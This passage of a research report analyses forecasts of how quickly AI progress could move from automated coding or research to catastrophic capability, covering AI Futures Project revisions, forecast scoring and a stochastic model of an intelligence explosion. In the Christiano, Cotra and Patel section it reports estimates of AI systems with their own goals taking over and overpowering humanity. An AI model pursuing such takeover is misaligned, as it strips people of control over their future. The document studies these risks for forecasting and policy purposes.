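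| AI Impacts, 2022 | Same | Same | 10% within 2 years, 60% within 30 | Same | History |
| Davidson, 2023 | AI could do all cognitive tasks | Superintelligence | Probably under a year | Rough argument, assuming that a thousandfold gain in software is enough | Still in use, untested |
| AI 2027, April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Superintelligence | 9 months | Scenario based on guessed research times and speed-ups | Replaced by its authors |
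| AI Futures Model, December 2025 | Automated coder | Superintelligence | 38 months | Simulation, subtracting one representative date from another | Replaced by its authors |
| Alexander, June 2026 | AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | AI does half of them | 25% under 3 years, 50% under 10 | Personal judgement | Current, but measures adoption |
| Halstead, August 2026 | Automated coder | TED-AI | At least 25% within 2 years and 50% within 5 | Simulation with limits, assuming progress as fast as technically feasible | Overtaken by November's forecast |
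| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | SAR | TED-AI | Usually months, if SAR arrives in 2027 | Inferred from two dates, assuming no deliberate slowdown | Current |

Different endpoints explain much of the spread, but not all of it. AI 2027 and the December 2025 model use nearly the same start and end points, yet the later estimate, published eight months after the first, is four times as long. In between, the AI Futures Project had changed its assumptions about how a takeoff would work, though nobody had observed one.

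### How the AI Futures forecasts moved

Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing AI 2027, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. In that post, Scott Alexander suggested reading the scenario, published in April 2025, as a fast one, at about the 80th percentile. Eli Lifland's median for AGI also moved later during 2025, from 2031 in April to 2033 in July and 2035 in November. In December, the AI Futures Project's new model put full coding automation three to five years later than the old one. The project attributed much of the difference to a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before full automation.

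In 2026 the dates moved back. The table shows median dates for the automated coder.

| Forecast published | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

*Q1 2026 timelines update* lists the reasons for April's change, including a revised METR test and results from three new models. Kokotajlo also shortened his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to four. He lowered his estimate of the 80 per cent time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. At a four-month doubling time, that change alone makes the date about six months earlier.

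In April, the two forecasters also moved their medians for TED-AI about a year and a half earlier. Their medians for the automated coder had moved by about the same amount, so the gap between the two milestones hardly changed. In August, the team made the model more realistic by including the time needed to train a new AI with each set of improvements. This made the predicted takeoff somewhat slower, even as its start date moved earlier.

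Some of the apparent movement comes from comparing different kinds of figures. The scenario's 2027 was Kokotajlo's most likely year, and *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since* criticizes several newspapers for comparing it with a median from the new model. 一色 makes the same kind of comparison and reports a delay of about four years. The milestone also changed, from the superhuman coder of 2025 to an automated coder, which is somewhat less demanding. Then in August the authors agreed to forecast what would happen if AI advanced as fast as technically feasible, which only some of them had assumed before.

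### Whether the revisions show learning or instability

The AI 2027 project's November forecast suggests that its estimates can change a lot with a new data point. Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's report on Anthropic that AI was making the company's progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive of theirs, had put the chance of an acceleration that large by November at less than 4 per cent.

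When something so unlikely happens, a large revision is reasonable. Suppose someone gives an 80 per cent chance to a model that puts this acceleration at 4 per cent, and a 20 per cent chance to a rival that puts it at 40. If the acceleration certainly happened, the probability that the rival is right becomes:

(0.2 × 0.4) ÷ (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.04) = 71%

But METR's estimate is uncertain, and most of the evidence for it is secret. If METR had a one-in-five chance of reporting such an estimate even without the acceleration, the probability of the rival hypothesis rises only to 36 per cent. How far to revise therefore depends as much on trust in METR as on how surprising its estimate is.

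After the surprise, the team used more than one method to update its forecast. Simple extrapolations put SAR between July 2027 and mid-2028. The team also ran its existing model and kept only the simulated futures that matched the acceleration it had inferred, which gave a median of February 2027. This filtered result deserves less weight than the others because it comes from a small and unusual fraction of the simulations, and because it assumes the model was right about everything else, although the team was still looking for the reasons the model had gone wrong. The team published quickly because it considered the matter urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though probably not ones that would change the main conclusions.

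August's forecast had looked more solid than it was. Kokotajlo tried three ways of dating the automated coder, based on time horizons, company revenue and how much AI speeds up coding. They gave similar answers, and he became slightly more confident. But he had chosen the inputs to all three, and small changes to those inputs matter a lot. The simplest version uses this formula:

time to an automated coder = log₂((speed-up needed − 1) ÷ (present speed-up − 1)) × doubling time

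Kokotajlo thought that AI made coding twice as fast, that the gain (the speed-up minus 1) doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would require a twentyfold speed-up. With these inputs, the formula gives a wait of 21 months, until May 2028. A survey of Anthropic's staff had suggested a fourfold speed-up, and the team's corrected trend gave a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Those figures, which were also available in August, give a wait of nine months, until May 2027.

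Mowshowitz thinks many people who revised their forecasts in November should have done so earlier. Anthropic and OpenAI had already described their internal progress, so he thinks METR's findings should have been expected. He notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 times faster progress six weeks before METR's report. Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration either.

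There is a mathematical test for overreaction. If a forecaster starts with probability *p* that something will happen and uses evidence well, the squares of all later changes in the forecast should add up on average to *p*(1 − *p*), which is never more than 0.25. Someone who goes from 50 per cent to 20, then 60, 30 and 70, has already reached 0.50. The AI Futures Project publishes full probability distributions, so an outsider could apply this test to its forecasts. The medians alone aren't enough for the test, but they moved years later and then back again, which suggests some overreaction. The revisions also followed specific evidence the project named, so they reflect learning as well. The clearest fault is that the published ranges were too narrow.

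### Christiano, Cotra and Patel

Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself, gave three public lectures in November 2026. In the first, he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years and a meaningful risk within six to 12 months (Christiano, 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). By a takeover he meant that AI systems with their own goals would control what happens on Earth and that people could not stop them. He thought the chance of a takeover would be "something like a coin flip" if developers built AI in the fastest and easiest way. He added that any figure was a subjective opinion, because no quantitative model or set of comparable events could supply one. In the second lecture, he said there was a meaningful risk within six to 18 months, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely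 to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026).

In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Paul Christiano gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down, as quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. He put the risk of losing control in that year nearer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent, and well above 10 per cent if developers went at full speed. These figures are fairly consistent. If superintelligence has a one-in-three chance and a takeover would follow half the time, the risk is about 17 per cent.

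In 2023 Christiano told the Dwarkesh Podcast that he put the chance of AI able to build a Dyson sphere, a vast array of solar collectors around the Sun, at 15 per cent by 2030 and 40 per cent by 2040. That is a more extreme ability than superintelligence as he described it in 2026, so the different endpoints explain some of the gap between his forecasts. Most of it is probably a real change of mind, since he now says his biggest forecasting error was to expect slower progress. He attributed his latest revision to AI's results in mathematics and computer science research and to the report from METR. In the second lecture he asked what would happen if machine learning had a surge like the one in mathematics that October. He acknowledged that machine learning is messier than mathematics and needs more computing power, and both differences make mathematics an uncertain guide.

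Ajeya Cotra came closer than Christiano to forecasting the interval. Mother Jones reports that she said some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. She also expected that AI systems emerging from the self-improvement feedback loop could develop new weapons very quickly and overpower humanity very easily. If she is right, almost no time would pass between the end of an intelligence explosion and catastrophic capability, so the interval from full automation would be about as long as the explosion itself.

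The warnings from Cotra, Christiano and the AI Futures Project shouldn't count as three independent pieces of evidence, because all three relied heavily on METR's report, and Cotra and Christiano are married. Mother Jones found that even most people who worry about such risks thought the danger was a few years away rather than a few months.

Patel also changed his mind. In June 2025, he thought there was an even chance that, by 2032, AI would learn white-collar jobs as easily as people do. In his November 2026 essay, he predicts AI "at least as good as the best human experts in every field" by 2030, according to The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap*. The new prediction is for a more demanding ability at an earlier date, but it doesn't include an estimate of how long danger would take to follow.

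### Those who moved less

Mowshowitz put the chance of SAR in 2027 below 50 per cent, though not far below. He would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028, provided that nobody deliberately slows down. He therefore disagrees with the AI Futures Project by only months or a year or two. He thought some people were treating a possibility as their main expectation, and he warned that noisy measurements of an accelerating trend can produce very different dates.

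In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam objected to the trend itself, using records of real work inside OpenAI and Google. He notes that his critique uses little or no data from Anthropic, which had not released comparable records. METR studied Anthropic and Naam studied its competitors, so both could be right about the companies they looked at. Data from Anthropic on how often its AI succeeds at research tasks of different lengths would settle more of this disagreement than another benchmark would.

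Other sceptics gave Mother Jones two reasons for doubt that apply to the interval as well as the date. Recent progress has come with huge increases in money and computing power, which may not continue, and an AI that gets better at AI research may not become dangerous at the same rate. These reasons don't show that the interval will be long, but a forecast of a few months has to assume that neither would cause a long delay.

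### Scoring forecasts of AI progress

No one can score a forecast of the interval until AI reaches the milestone, but we can check how the same forecasters did on earlier questions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) put measurable progress at about 65 per cent of the pace in their scenario. A preliminary update in July put it at about 75 per cent, and an August update at 70 to 90 per cent. The February and August grades are not fully comparable, because the August one left out some older predictions, such as those about benchmarks in mid-2025. In November, Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that AI's acceleration of research was five months ahead of the scenario.

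A slower pace also lengthens the interval. In AI 2027, takeoff takes all of 2027. At 65 per cent of that speed, it would last about 18 months, from late 2027 to mid-2029. This estimate assumes that progress after the milestone would be slower by the same proportion as progress before it. None of the grades can be used to test that assumption.

The results behind the 65 per cent average varied widely. Second Thoughts pointed out that, by the AI 2027 authors' own early estimate, the boost AI gave to research was only 17 per cent of what they had predicted. Most of the 65 per cent came from benchmark scores, data centres and similar measures. One reply was that AI companies' revenue had since passed the scenario's prediction. This is evidence that customers find the AI useful, but not that it speeds up research. AI 2027 also predicted that China would bring its AI projects together by mid-2026,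 but its authors had seen no sign of that.

Earlier forecasts based on computing power underestimated how fast AI would progress. Cotra's 2020 report gave a central estimate of the 2050s for AGI, and Davidson's 2023 model moved this to 2043. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* judges that Cotra's assumptions mostly held up but that her date is no longer plausible. A passage quoted under *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* attributes the error to algorithmic progress. It says Cotra and Davidson predicted spending and the price of computing quite well, but expected algorithms to improve by 30 per cent a year when the true figure was about 200 per cent. Over six years, the expected rate compounds to a fivefold gain and the true rate to a 700-fold one.

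The same mistake would distort a forecast of the time from the milestone to catastrophic capability. Suppose software has to become a thousand times as efficient between the two. That takes 26 years at 30 per cent growth a year and a little over six at 200 per cent, even without AI speeding up the research.

Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts and Todd himself also underestimated it, while company leaders expected slightly faster progress than occurred. He suggests that when company leaders said something would happen in six months, a listener should have expected it in six to 18 months.

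Two predictions from Anthropic will soon come due. At Davos in January 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the industry was six to 12 months from AI that could do most software engineering from start to finish, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026). The same article quotes the head of Anthropic's coding product as saying that AI already wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. But people still decided what to build and checked the results, so AI wasn't doing the whole job. Anthropic has also predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, which Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* considers unlikely. It gives the company some credit for making a prediction, but calls for more precision and for intermediate predictions that people could check along the way.

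Much older forecasts also predicted faster progress than occurred. Müller and Bostrom describe a poll of 67 computer scientists in the early 1970s, in which 17 per cent chose 20 years as the time until computers would show adult human intelligence. So the last few years don't prove that AI forecasts are always too cautious.

### Scoring forecasts of danger

In July 2023 Amodei told a US Senate subcommittee that AI could supply some of the difficult steps in making biological weapons, though incompletely and unreliably. He extrapolated to the systems he expected in two to three years (July 2025 to July 2026) and saw a substantial risk that AI would fill in all the missing pieces, allowing many more people to carry out large-scale attacks.

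Anthropic introduced its stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, 22 months after Amodei spoke, and its warning about Mythos 5 followed in June 2026. Both dates fit his forecast well, but they depend on judgements by the company he runs, and the 2025 decision was a precaution. The laboratory trial in the summer of 2025 found no clear sign that AI helped novices finish the main sequence of tasks, and his claim that many more people would be able to carry out attacks remains unproven.

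For a 2025 study, the Forecasting Research Institute asked independent specialists in biology and biosecurity when AI would match a team of leading virologists on a test of practical laboratory problems. Most expected this in 2030 or later. Testing in the spring of 2025 indicated that OpenAI's o3 model had already done it.

The specialists also estimated how this ability would affect the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. Their median estimate was 0.3 per cent without the ability and 1.5 per cent with it. Over ten years, this raises the risk from 3 per cent to 14 per cent. The ability arrived at least five years earlier than most of them had expected.

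But forecasters overestimated what people could do with AI's help. In the laboratory trial, specialists and forecasters had predicted that about five times as many participants with AI would complete the core sequence as actually did. AI can evidently pass a test about laboratory work years before it can make a beginner competent in a laboratory. Someone who estimates the date of catastrophic capability from a test score could therefore make the interval too short, even if experts have usually underestimated how soon AI will reach that score.

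Cybersecurity is the main exception so far, because AI agents did very well on hacking tests and broke into real organisations in the same year.

### What the record leaves out

Past forecasts can look biased even when the forecasters are not, if only the results that have already arrived are scored. Suppose experts in 2025 predict that 90 different AI results will each arrive in 2030, and ten of them arrive in every year from 2026 to 2034. On average the experts are right. But at the end of 2026 only ten results have arrived, each four years early, so scoring those alone makes the forecasts look too slow. The virology result is an example. Scores are fairer when they cover all the forecasts about a fixed date, including those for results that haven't arrived.

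Lifland and Kokotajlo deserve credit for grading their own forecasts in public, but they also chose the measures and how to combine them. Averaging their individual predictions would have raised February's score from about 65 per cent to 75, and taking the median would have raised it to 84. Startling forecasts are also more likely to enter the record, because journalists are more likely to quote them and forecasters who expect nothing unusual have little reason to publish quarterly updates. If a company adds safeguards because of a forecast of danger and no attack follows, people may conclude that the forecast was wrong, although a test with the safeguards off could show that it was right.

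Forecasts of a short interval will be testable first. Mowshowitz, in *AI #194*, expects some people to say that an ordinary 2027 would discredit everyone who thought superintelligence might arrive that year. He thinks they should lose some credibility, but only about as much as the forecaster Nate Silver would have lost if Hillary Clinton had won in 2016. Silver had given Donald Trump a real chance when others put Clinton's chance of winning at 99 per cent.

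How much trust a forecaster loses depends on the probability each person gave. Suppose one forecaster gives SAR a 60 per cent chance of arriving in 2027, another gives it 10 per cent, and we trust them equally beforehand. If the year passes without SAR, the first forecaster's share of our trust falls from 50 per cent to 31 per cent (0.4 ÷ 1.3). If SAR arrives, that share rises to 86 per cent (0.6 ÷ 0.7). If governments or companies deliberately slow AI down during the year, we would learn little about either forecaster from the result, because the November forecasts assumed no such slowdown.

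## Stating and revising a forecast under deep uncertainty

Past forecasting errors are a good reason to publish a wide range. How wide the range should be, and what could narrow it, depend on why the forecaster is unsure. More data would reduce only some kinds of uncertainty about the time from the milestone to catastrophic capability.

| Source of uncertainty | Example | Would more data reduce it? |
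|---|---|---|
| Vague endpoints | One person counts from automated coding, another from automated research | No, but a clearer definition would |
| Unknown parameters | The returns to research effort, *r*, may be above or below 1 | Yes |
| The wrong model | The equations leave out a bottleneck | Partly, once rival models predict different results |
| Chance | An important idea may take a week or a year to find | No |
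| Hidden evidence | Anthropic redacted much of what METR saw | The data already exist, so disclosure would |
| Forecasts that change behaviour | A warning persuades a government to slow AI down | No, but a separate forecast for each policy would help |

Two forecasters who publish the same range may need to respond differently to the same evidence. A good experiment measuring *r* should lead a forecaster to narrow a range of "one to ten years" if it is that wide because nobody has measured *r* well, but not if it is that wide because discoveries are unpredictable.

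Sarma and colleagues use the term reflexivity for forecasts that shape what they predict. A forecast of a short interval might persuade a government to intervene, which would lengthen the interval, or persuade investors to put more money into the leading company, which could shorten it.

### Why even a correct model gives a range of dates

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, study what chance alone does to the date of an intelligence explosion. They start from the standard equation for AI that improves its own software and assume that it is correct and that everyone knows its parameters. The usual version treats progress as smooth, so it gives a single date at which software becomes infinitely good. Li and colleagues replace the smooth progress with separate ideas that arrive at random. Each idea multiplies software quality by 1 + *h*, and better software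 brings the next idea sooner on average:

average wait after *n* ideas = first average wait × (1 + *h*)^(−ε*n*)

As before, ε measures how strongly better software speeds up further progress. Li and colleagues take their inputs from the paper by Chan and colleagues, where ε is 0.39 and software quality at first doubles every 4.5 months. If every idea doubles the quality, the average waits are 4.5 months, 3.4 months, 2.6 months and so on, each 76 per cent as long as the one before. These averages add up to 19 months, but the actual waits vary, so the total does too.

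| Improvement from each idea | Average time to the explosion | 90 per cent range | Chance within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 16.7 months | 15.5–17.9 months | Almost zero |
| 10 per cent | 17.0 months | 13.4–21.0 months | 0.7% |
| Doubling | 19.0 months | 9.7–31.9 months | 14% |
| Tenfold | 25.2 months | 6.9–57.0 months | 20% |

When progress consists of many small ideas, short and long waits between them cancel out and the date is fairly predictable. When it consists of a few large ideas, most of the uncertainty comes from the early waits. If each idea doubles software quality, for example, the first three waits account for about 80 per cent of the variance in the total. Nobody knows which row is closest to real AI research, because no data directly measure the size of an idea. Li and colleagues present their numbers as illustrations, not forecasts.

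The relative uncertainty about the explosion's date stays the same as the explosion gets closer. With ideas that double the quality, the average time left is always 4.2 times the current average doubling time, with a 90 per cent range of 2.1 to 7.1 times. If software is doubling every month, the explosion is about four months away, with a range of about two to seven. A government that needs 12 months to respond and wants a 95 per cent chance of finishing in time has to start while the doubling time is at least 5.6 months. In this example, the doubling time is already down to 4.5 months when the loop starts, so the government would have to start responding before then.

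In this model, an explosion is certain if *r* is above 1 and impossible otherwise. Chance affects only the date, so not knowing *r* matters more. Li and colleagues fit a probability distribution to Ho and Whitfill's range for *r* in computer vision, 0.73 to 2.09, which gives a 74 per cent chance that *r* is above 1. If it is, the median wait is 17 months, with a 15 per cent chance of more than five years and a 7 per cent chance of more than ten. The mean wait is infinite because the wait grows without limit as *r* approaches 1 from above, so a forecaster who is unsure of *r* should report percentiles instead of a mean.

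The infinity also depends on the model's structure. It disappears if an idea improves the AI workforce only after a fixed delay, such as a three-month training run, as Ord's argument about generation times suggests. Software still improves extraordinarily fast. With a three-month delay and *r* at about 1.39, the logarithm of software quality doubles roughly every six months. A real danger would arrive at some finite level of ability, so the date when the model reaches infinity is a poor substitute for the date when the danger would arrive.

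The model can also show how a forecast might change the outcome it predicts. If a warning led the company to permanently move half of its AI researchers to safety work, the smooth version's predicted time would increase from about 17 months to about 44.

### How early anyone could recognise the acceleration

Li and colleagues also ask how soon an observer could tell accelerating progress from steady progress. They make the task easy by assuming that the observer sees every idea arrive, knows the starting pace, and knows exactly how much each idea would speed up the next if progress were accelerating. After a fixed number of ideas, the observer must decide whether progress is accelerating or steady, with at most a 5 per cent chance of error either way.

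| Improvement from each idea | Ideas needed | Average time until the decision | Time left, 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 130 | 6.6 months | 9.4–10.8 months |
| 10 per cent | 30 | 11.4 months | 4.4–6.9 months |
| Doubling | 9 | 17.3 months | 0.9–2.8 months |
| Tenfold | 5 | 24.9 months | 2–19 days |

The first few waits are almost useless, because steady and accelerating progress predict nearly the same thing at the start. The evidence then builds up with the cube of the number of ideas. For small ideas, the number needed is approximately:

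ideas needed ≈ 3.2 × [ε ln(1 + *h*)]^(−2/3)

If each idea speeds up the next by only an eighth as much, the observer needs four times as many ideas, but small ideas arrive so much more often that the decision still comes earlier. If each idea doubles the quality, the observer usually has less than two months left at the decision, and progress is already more than ten times as fast.

In practice, nobody outside a company knows the starting pace exactly. Li and colleagues suggest but don't prove that an observer who has to estimate it would need about 1.6 times as many ideas as one who knows it. Ideas are also hard to count. For example, in October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by one of its models, and it isn't obvious how many ideas they contain. OpenAI grouped them into 372 families of related results, and withdrew three a day later because of a sign error.

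However, a real observer can also interview staff and examine computing budgets, as METR did at Anthropic, so the calculation doesn't set a strict limit on how early people could notice an explosion. It does suggest that a government waiting for statistical proof from a public chart could run out of time.

### A singularity dated to a Friday

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot applied the equation behind these models to world population in *Doomsday* (1960). They fitted a curve to 24 population estimates from between the year 0 and 1958. On this curve, the growth rate rises in proportion to the population, as in the software equation with ε close to 1. Each doubling takes half as long as the last, so the population becomes infinite on a definite day, which they calculated as Friday, 13 November 2026.

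The forecast did well for decades. A simple version of the curve has the population doubling between 1960 and 1993, and Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* notes that the real population was still above the curve in 1994. The next two doublings were due by about 2010 and by 2018, and neither happened. *End of the world in 2026?* extends the data and finds that the population fell away from the curve around 2000. On November 13, 2026, a little over eight billion people were alive.

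The article attributes the end of the trend to limited resources, which the formula left out. Falling birth rates are probably a better explanation, since families in most countries began having fewer children well before food or space ran out. Either way, two thousand years of data and more than thirty years of successful prediction did not show when the trend would end. The precise date was also misleading, since the data could not determine even the century. The same article finds that a curve with a slightly different exponent and a doomsday around 2100 also fits reasonably well.

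The paper said only that the population would approach infinity on that date "if it grows as it has grown". Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that von Foerster did not really believe it would happen. Umpleby's list of papers includes a 1962 reply by the three scientists with "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts'" in its title. A projection describes what follows if a trend continues, and a forecast adds the probability that it will continue. An estimate of the time to a software explosion is a projection unless it includes that probability.

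### Whether to give a number at all

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that people can rarely predict the timing of a major technical development more than a year or two ahead. In 1901, for example, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before they achieved it. Yudkowsky thinks that when researchers say something is decades off, they are often reporting only that they can't see how to do it, and they could feel that way whether the breakthrough is fifty years away or two. The date also depends on what the leading team knows, and most experts don't have that knowledge.

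He once questioned a panel of well-known AI researchers who had mostly agreed that AGI was far away. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers. One predicted that AI would not reach 80 or 90 per cent on a test of resolving ambiguous pronouns. Within months, a new system had reached about 70 per cent, still below that threshold but much closer to it than before.

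The title of Yudkowsky's essay comes from a 1968 experiment in which psychologists let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone reacted 75 per cent of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke reacted only 10 per cent. A fire alarm makes it socially acceptable to leave, even though smoke is better evidence of a fire. Yudkowsky expected AI to produce plenty of warning signs but no equivalent of a fire alarm, because people could always argue about what each advance meant. The disagreement over whether Anthropic had crossed its own research threshold in 2026 fits this expectation well, even though that threshold was a number fixed in advance.

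Yudkowsky allowed that people can sometimes say useful things about what would follow a development without knowing when it will come. A forecast of the time from a milestone to catastrophic capability is partly this kind of claim, because it doesn't require the milestone's date. But it is still a forecast of timing, so most of his argument applies to it.

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares take the same position on the website of their book, If Anyone Builds It. They say that nobody knows when dangerous AI will arrive, and that this ignorance is no reason to think it is far away. They cite Metaculus, where the estimated date for general AI moved from 2049 to 2037 and then to 2033 between 2021 and 2023. Superforecasters also gave only a 2.3 per cent chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so that July. In both examples, progress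 came sooner than expected. But other forecasts shifted to later dates during 2025, so the examples are better evidence that dates are uncertain than that forecasts should be moved earlier.

Even people who decline to give a date usually have a range in mind. MIRI's *The Problem* says the institute would be uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. Adding probabilities would make this forecast easier to check.

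Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways: with the record of similar events, with a reliable theory, or with personal judgement backed by a good track record. Insurers have records of car accidents, and astronomers can combine physics with thousands of observed impacts to estimate the risk from large asteroids. Human extinction from AI has no similar events and no such theory, so forecasters have to rely on judgement, and their judgements vary widely. In a 2022 tournament, the median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 per cent among AI experts and 0.38 per cent among superforecasters, even after the two groups had spent months trying to persuade each other.

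They also show that you can't tell from a track record who exaggerates small risks. Suppose two forecasters always know the true probability, but one of them never gives a figure below 1 per cent. Under the Brier score, which averages the squared difference between each probability and the result (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), it would take about a trillion forecasts to be confident which of them was better.

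Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strong against precise probabilities of extinction but weaker against forecasts of the interval, where the disputed probabilities are usually 10 or 50 per cent rather than one in a million. They also support forecasting AI milestones if the outcomes are clear. But the interval will occur only once for any pair of endpoints, and no past event closely resembles it, so their doubts about whether forecasters have similar events or a track record to rely on still apply. Their advice to trust superforecasters over AI experts now looks worse, at least on AI progress, which superforecasters underestimated more than the experts did.

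Narayanan and Kapoor also make a political argument that governments owe people an explanation before restricting what they do, and that a guess doesn't count as an explanation. This is a good reason to demand more evidence for a ban on open models than for a stockpile of protective equipment. They therefore recommend policies that suit a range of estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible. A reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, and that a good policy should also help if the risk is high.

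The main reply to people who object to giving probabilities is that a decision implies one whether or not anyone writes it down. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion and would prevent $20 billion of damage if the danger arrives within a year. It is worth buying if the chance of the danger arriving in that time is above 5 per cent. An official who refuses to give a number and doesn't buy the safeguard is acting as if the chance were lower. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, written by an employee of Metaculus, adds that published probabilities let people see who predicts AI progress well and can be used alongside scenarios.

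Policy often needs much less precision than forecasters' disagreements suggest. A forecaster who puts the risk at 10 per cent and one who puts it at 60 per cent might both support the same safeguard. A risk researcher commenting on AI critic Gary Marcus's newsletter therefore recommended working out the decision thresholds before estimating the risk. Sarma and colleagues compare this with defence planning, where officials prepare for plausible and serious events without first agreeing how likely they are.

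Forecasters who doubt their model should widen the forecast at both ends. Suppose a forecast has a median of four years and assumes that, until the danger arrives, it is equally likely to arrive in any given month. That forecast gives a 16 per cent chance of arrival within one year and an 18 per cent chance of more than ten. If the forecaster then moves a quarter of the weight to a model that is four times as fast and another quarter to one that is four times as slow, the chance within a year rises to 22 per cent and the chance of more than ten years to 25 per cent. The median falls only slightly, to 3.6 years. Uncertainty alone is therefore not a reason to expect a long interval or a short one. A separate and better argument for preparing early is that a late response would be disastrous.

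### Three models and a quiet year

Suppose a forecaster can't choose between three models of the interval. In the fast one, automated research leads to catastrophic capability with few obstacles, and the median is one year. In the middle one, experiments and physical work slow things down, and the median is four years. In the slow one, the danger needs an idea that nobody has had yet, and the median is 20 years. The forecaster gives them weights of 40, 40 and 20 per cent. Each model is exponential, with a constant chance each month, so the combined forecast is:

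chance of no danger after *t* years = 0.4 × 2^(−*t*) + 0.4 × 2^(−*t*/4) + 0.2 × 2^(−*t*/20)

The probability that the danger has not arrived after one year is 0.20 + 0.34 + 0.19 = 0.73, so the chance that it arrives within a year is 27 per cent. The median wait is about 2.6 years, and there is a 21 per cent chance of waiting more than ten. None of the three models on its own gives both a substantial early risk and a long tail.

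If a year passes without the danger appearing, the forecaster multiplies each model's weight by the chance of such a year under that model, which is 50 per cent for the fast model, 84 per cent for the middle one and 97 per cent for the slow one. The forecaster then divides each result by their total, 0.73, so that the new weights add up to 100 per cent. The table continues the calculation.

| Years without the danger | Fast | Middle | Slow | Chance in the next year | Median further wait |
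|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% | 20% | 27% | 2.6 years |
| 1 | 27.4% | 46.1% | 26.5% | 22% | 3.7 years |
| 3 | 10.7% | 50.8% | 38.5% | 15% | 5.9 years |
| 5 | 3.6% | 48.2% | 48.2% | 11% | 7.6 years |

One quiet year weakens the fast model but doesn't refute it, because under that model the year had an even chance of being quiet. The model's weight takes about four and a half quiet years to fall below 5 per cent. But a quiet first year would rule out a fast model under which the danger was certain to arrive between six and 12 months after the milestone. A forecaster should therefore publish each model's spread as well as its median.

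Under the exponential models, the expected remaining wait also stays the same however long the wait has already lasted. A commenter under Yudkowsky's essay compares this to rolling a 20-sided die until it lands on 1. The expected number of further rolls is always 20, even just before the last one. Someone certain of the fast model would say "about a year" every year until the danger arrived. This wouldn't be dishonest, but someone with any doubt about the model should trust it less after each year that the danger doesn't arrive.

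### A form for the forecast

The form below uses the three-model example and the endpoints from the question suggested earlier. The period starts when AI does research with no human involved (AL5) and ends when AI can help make novel weapons (CB-2). All the probabilities are illustrative.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Start | Anthropic reports AL5 across all the AI research it measures |
| End | The UK's AI Security Institute publishes a finding that a model from any developer, tested with its safeguards off, meets Anthropic's CB-2 definition of 1 January 2027 |
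| Conditions | The start comes before 2030, and no government halts frontier training before the end |
| Chance that the end comes first | 15% |
| Percentiles in the other cases | 10th: 4 months; 50th: 2.6 years; 90th: 22 years |
| Largest source of doubt | Which of the three models is right |
| What would change it | A second group reads METR's full evidence and confirms, or disputes, that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic |
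| Next review | In four months, or as soon as Anthropic reports AL5 |

The conditions a forecast assumes need the most care. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay noted that an asteroid forecast has an obvious baseline, in which nobody tries to deflect the asteroid. AI has no such baseline, because companies work on making their systems controllable in order to sell them. The forecaster therefore has to choose which policies to assume and state them, and can then give a second set of percentiles for a world in which a government halts training.

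The entry on what would change the forecast is more useful with numbers. If the forecaster thinks a confirmation is twice as likely under the fast model as under the other two, a confirmation should raise the fast model's weight from 40 to 57 per cent. If a dispute is half as likely under the fast model, a dispute should cut that weight from 40 to 25 per cent. Writing these figures down beforehand makes an unwelcome result harder to explain away. The review date should depend on how fast AI is improving. In Li and colleagues' example, the explosion has a 5 per cent chance of arriving within about two doubling times, so one review every doubling time is a sensible minimum.

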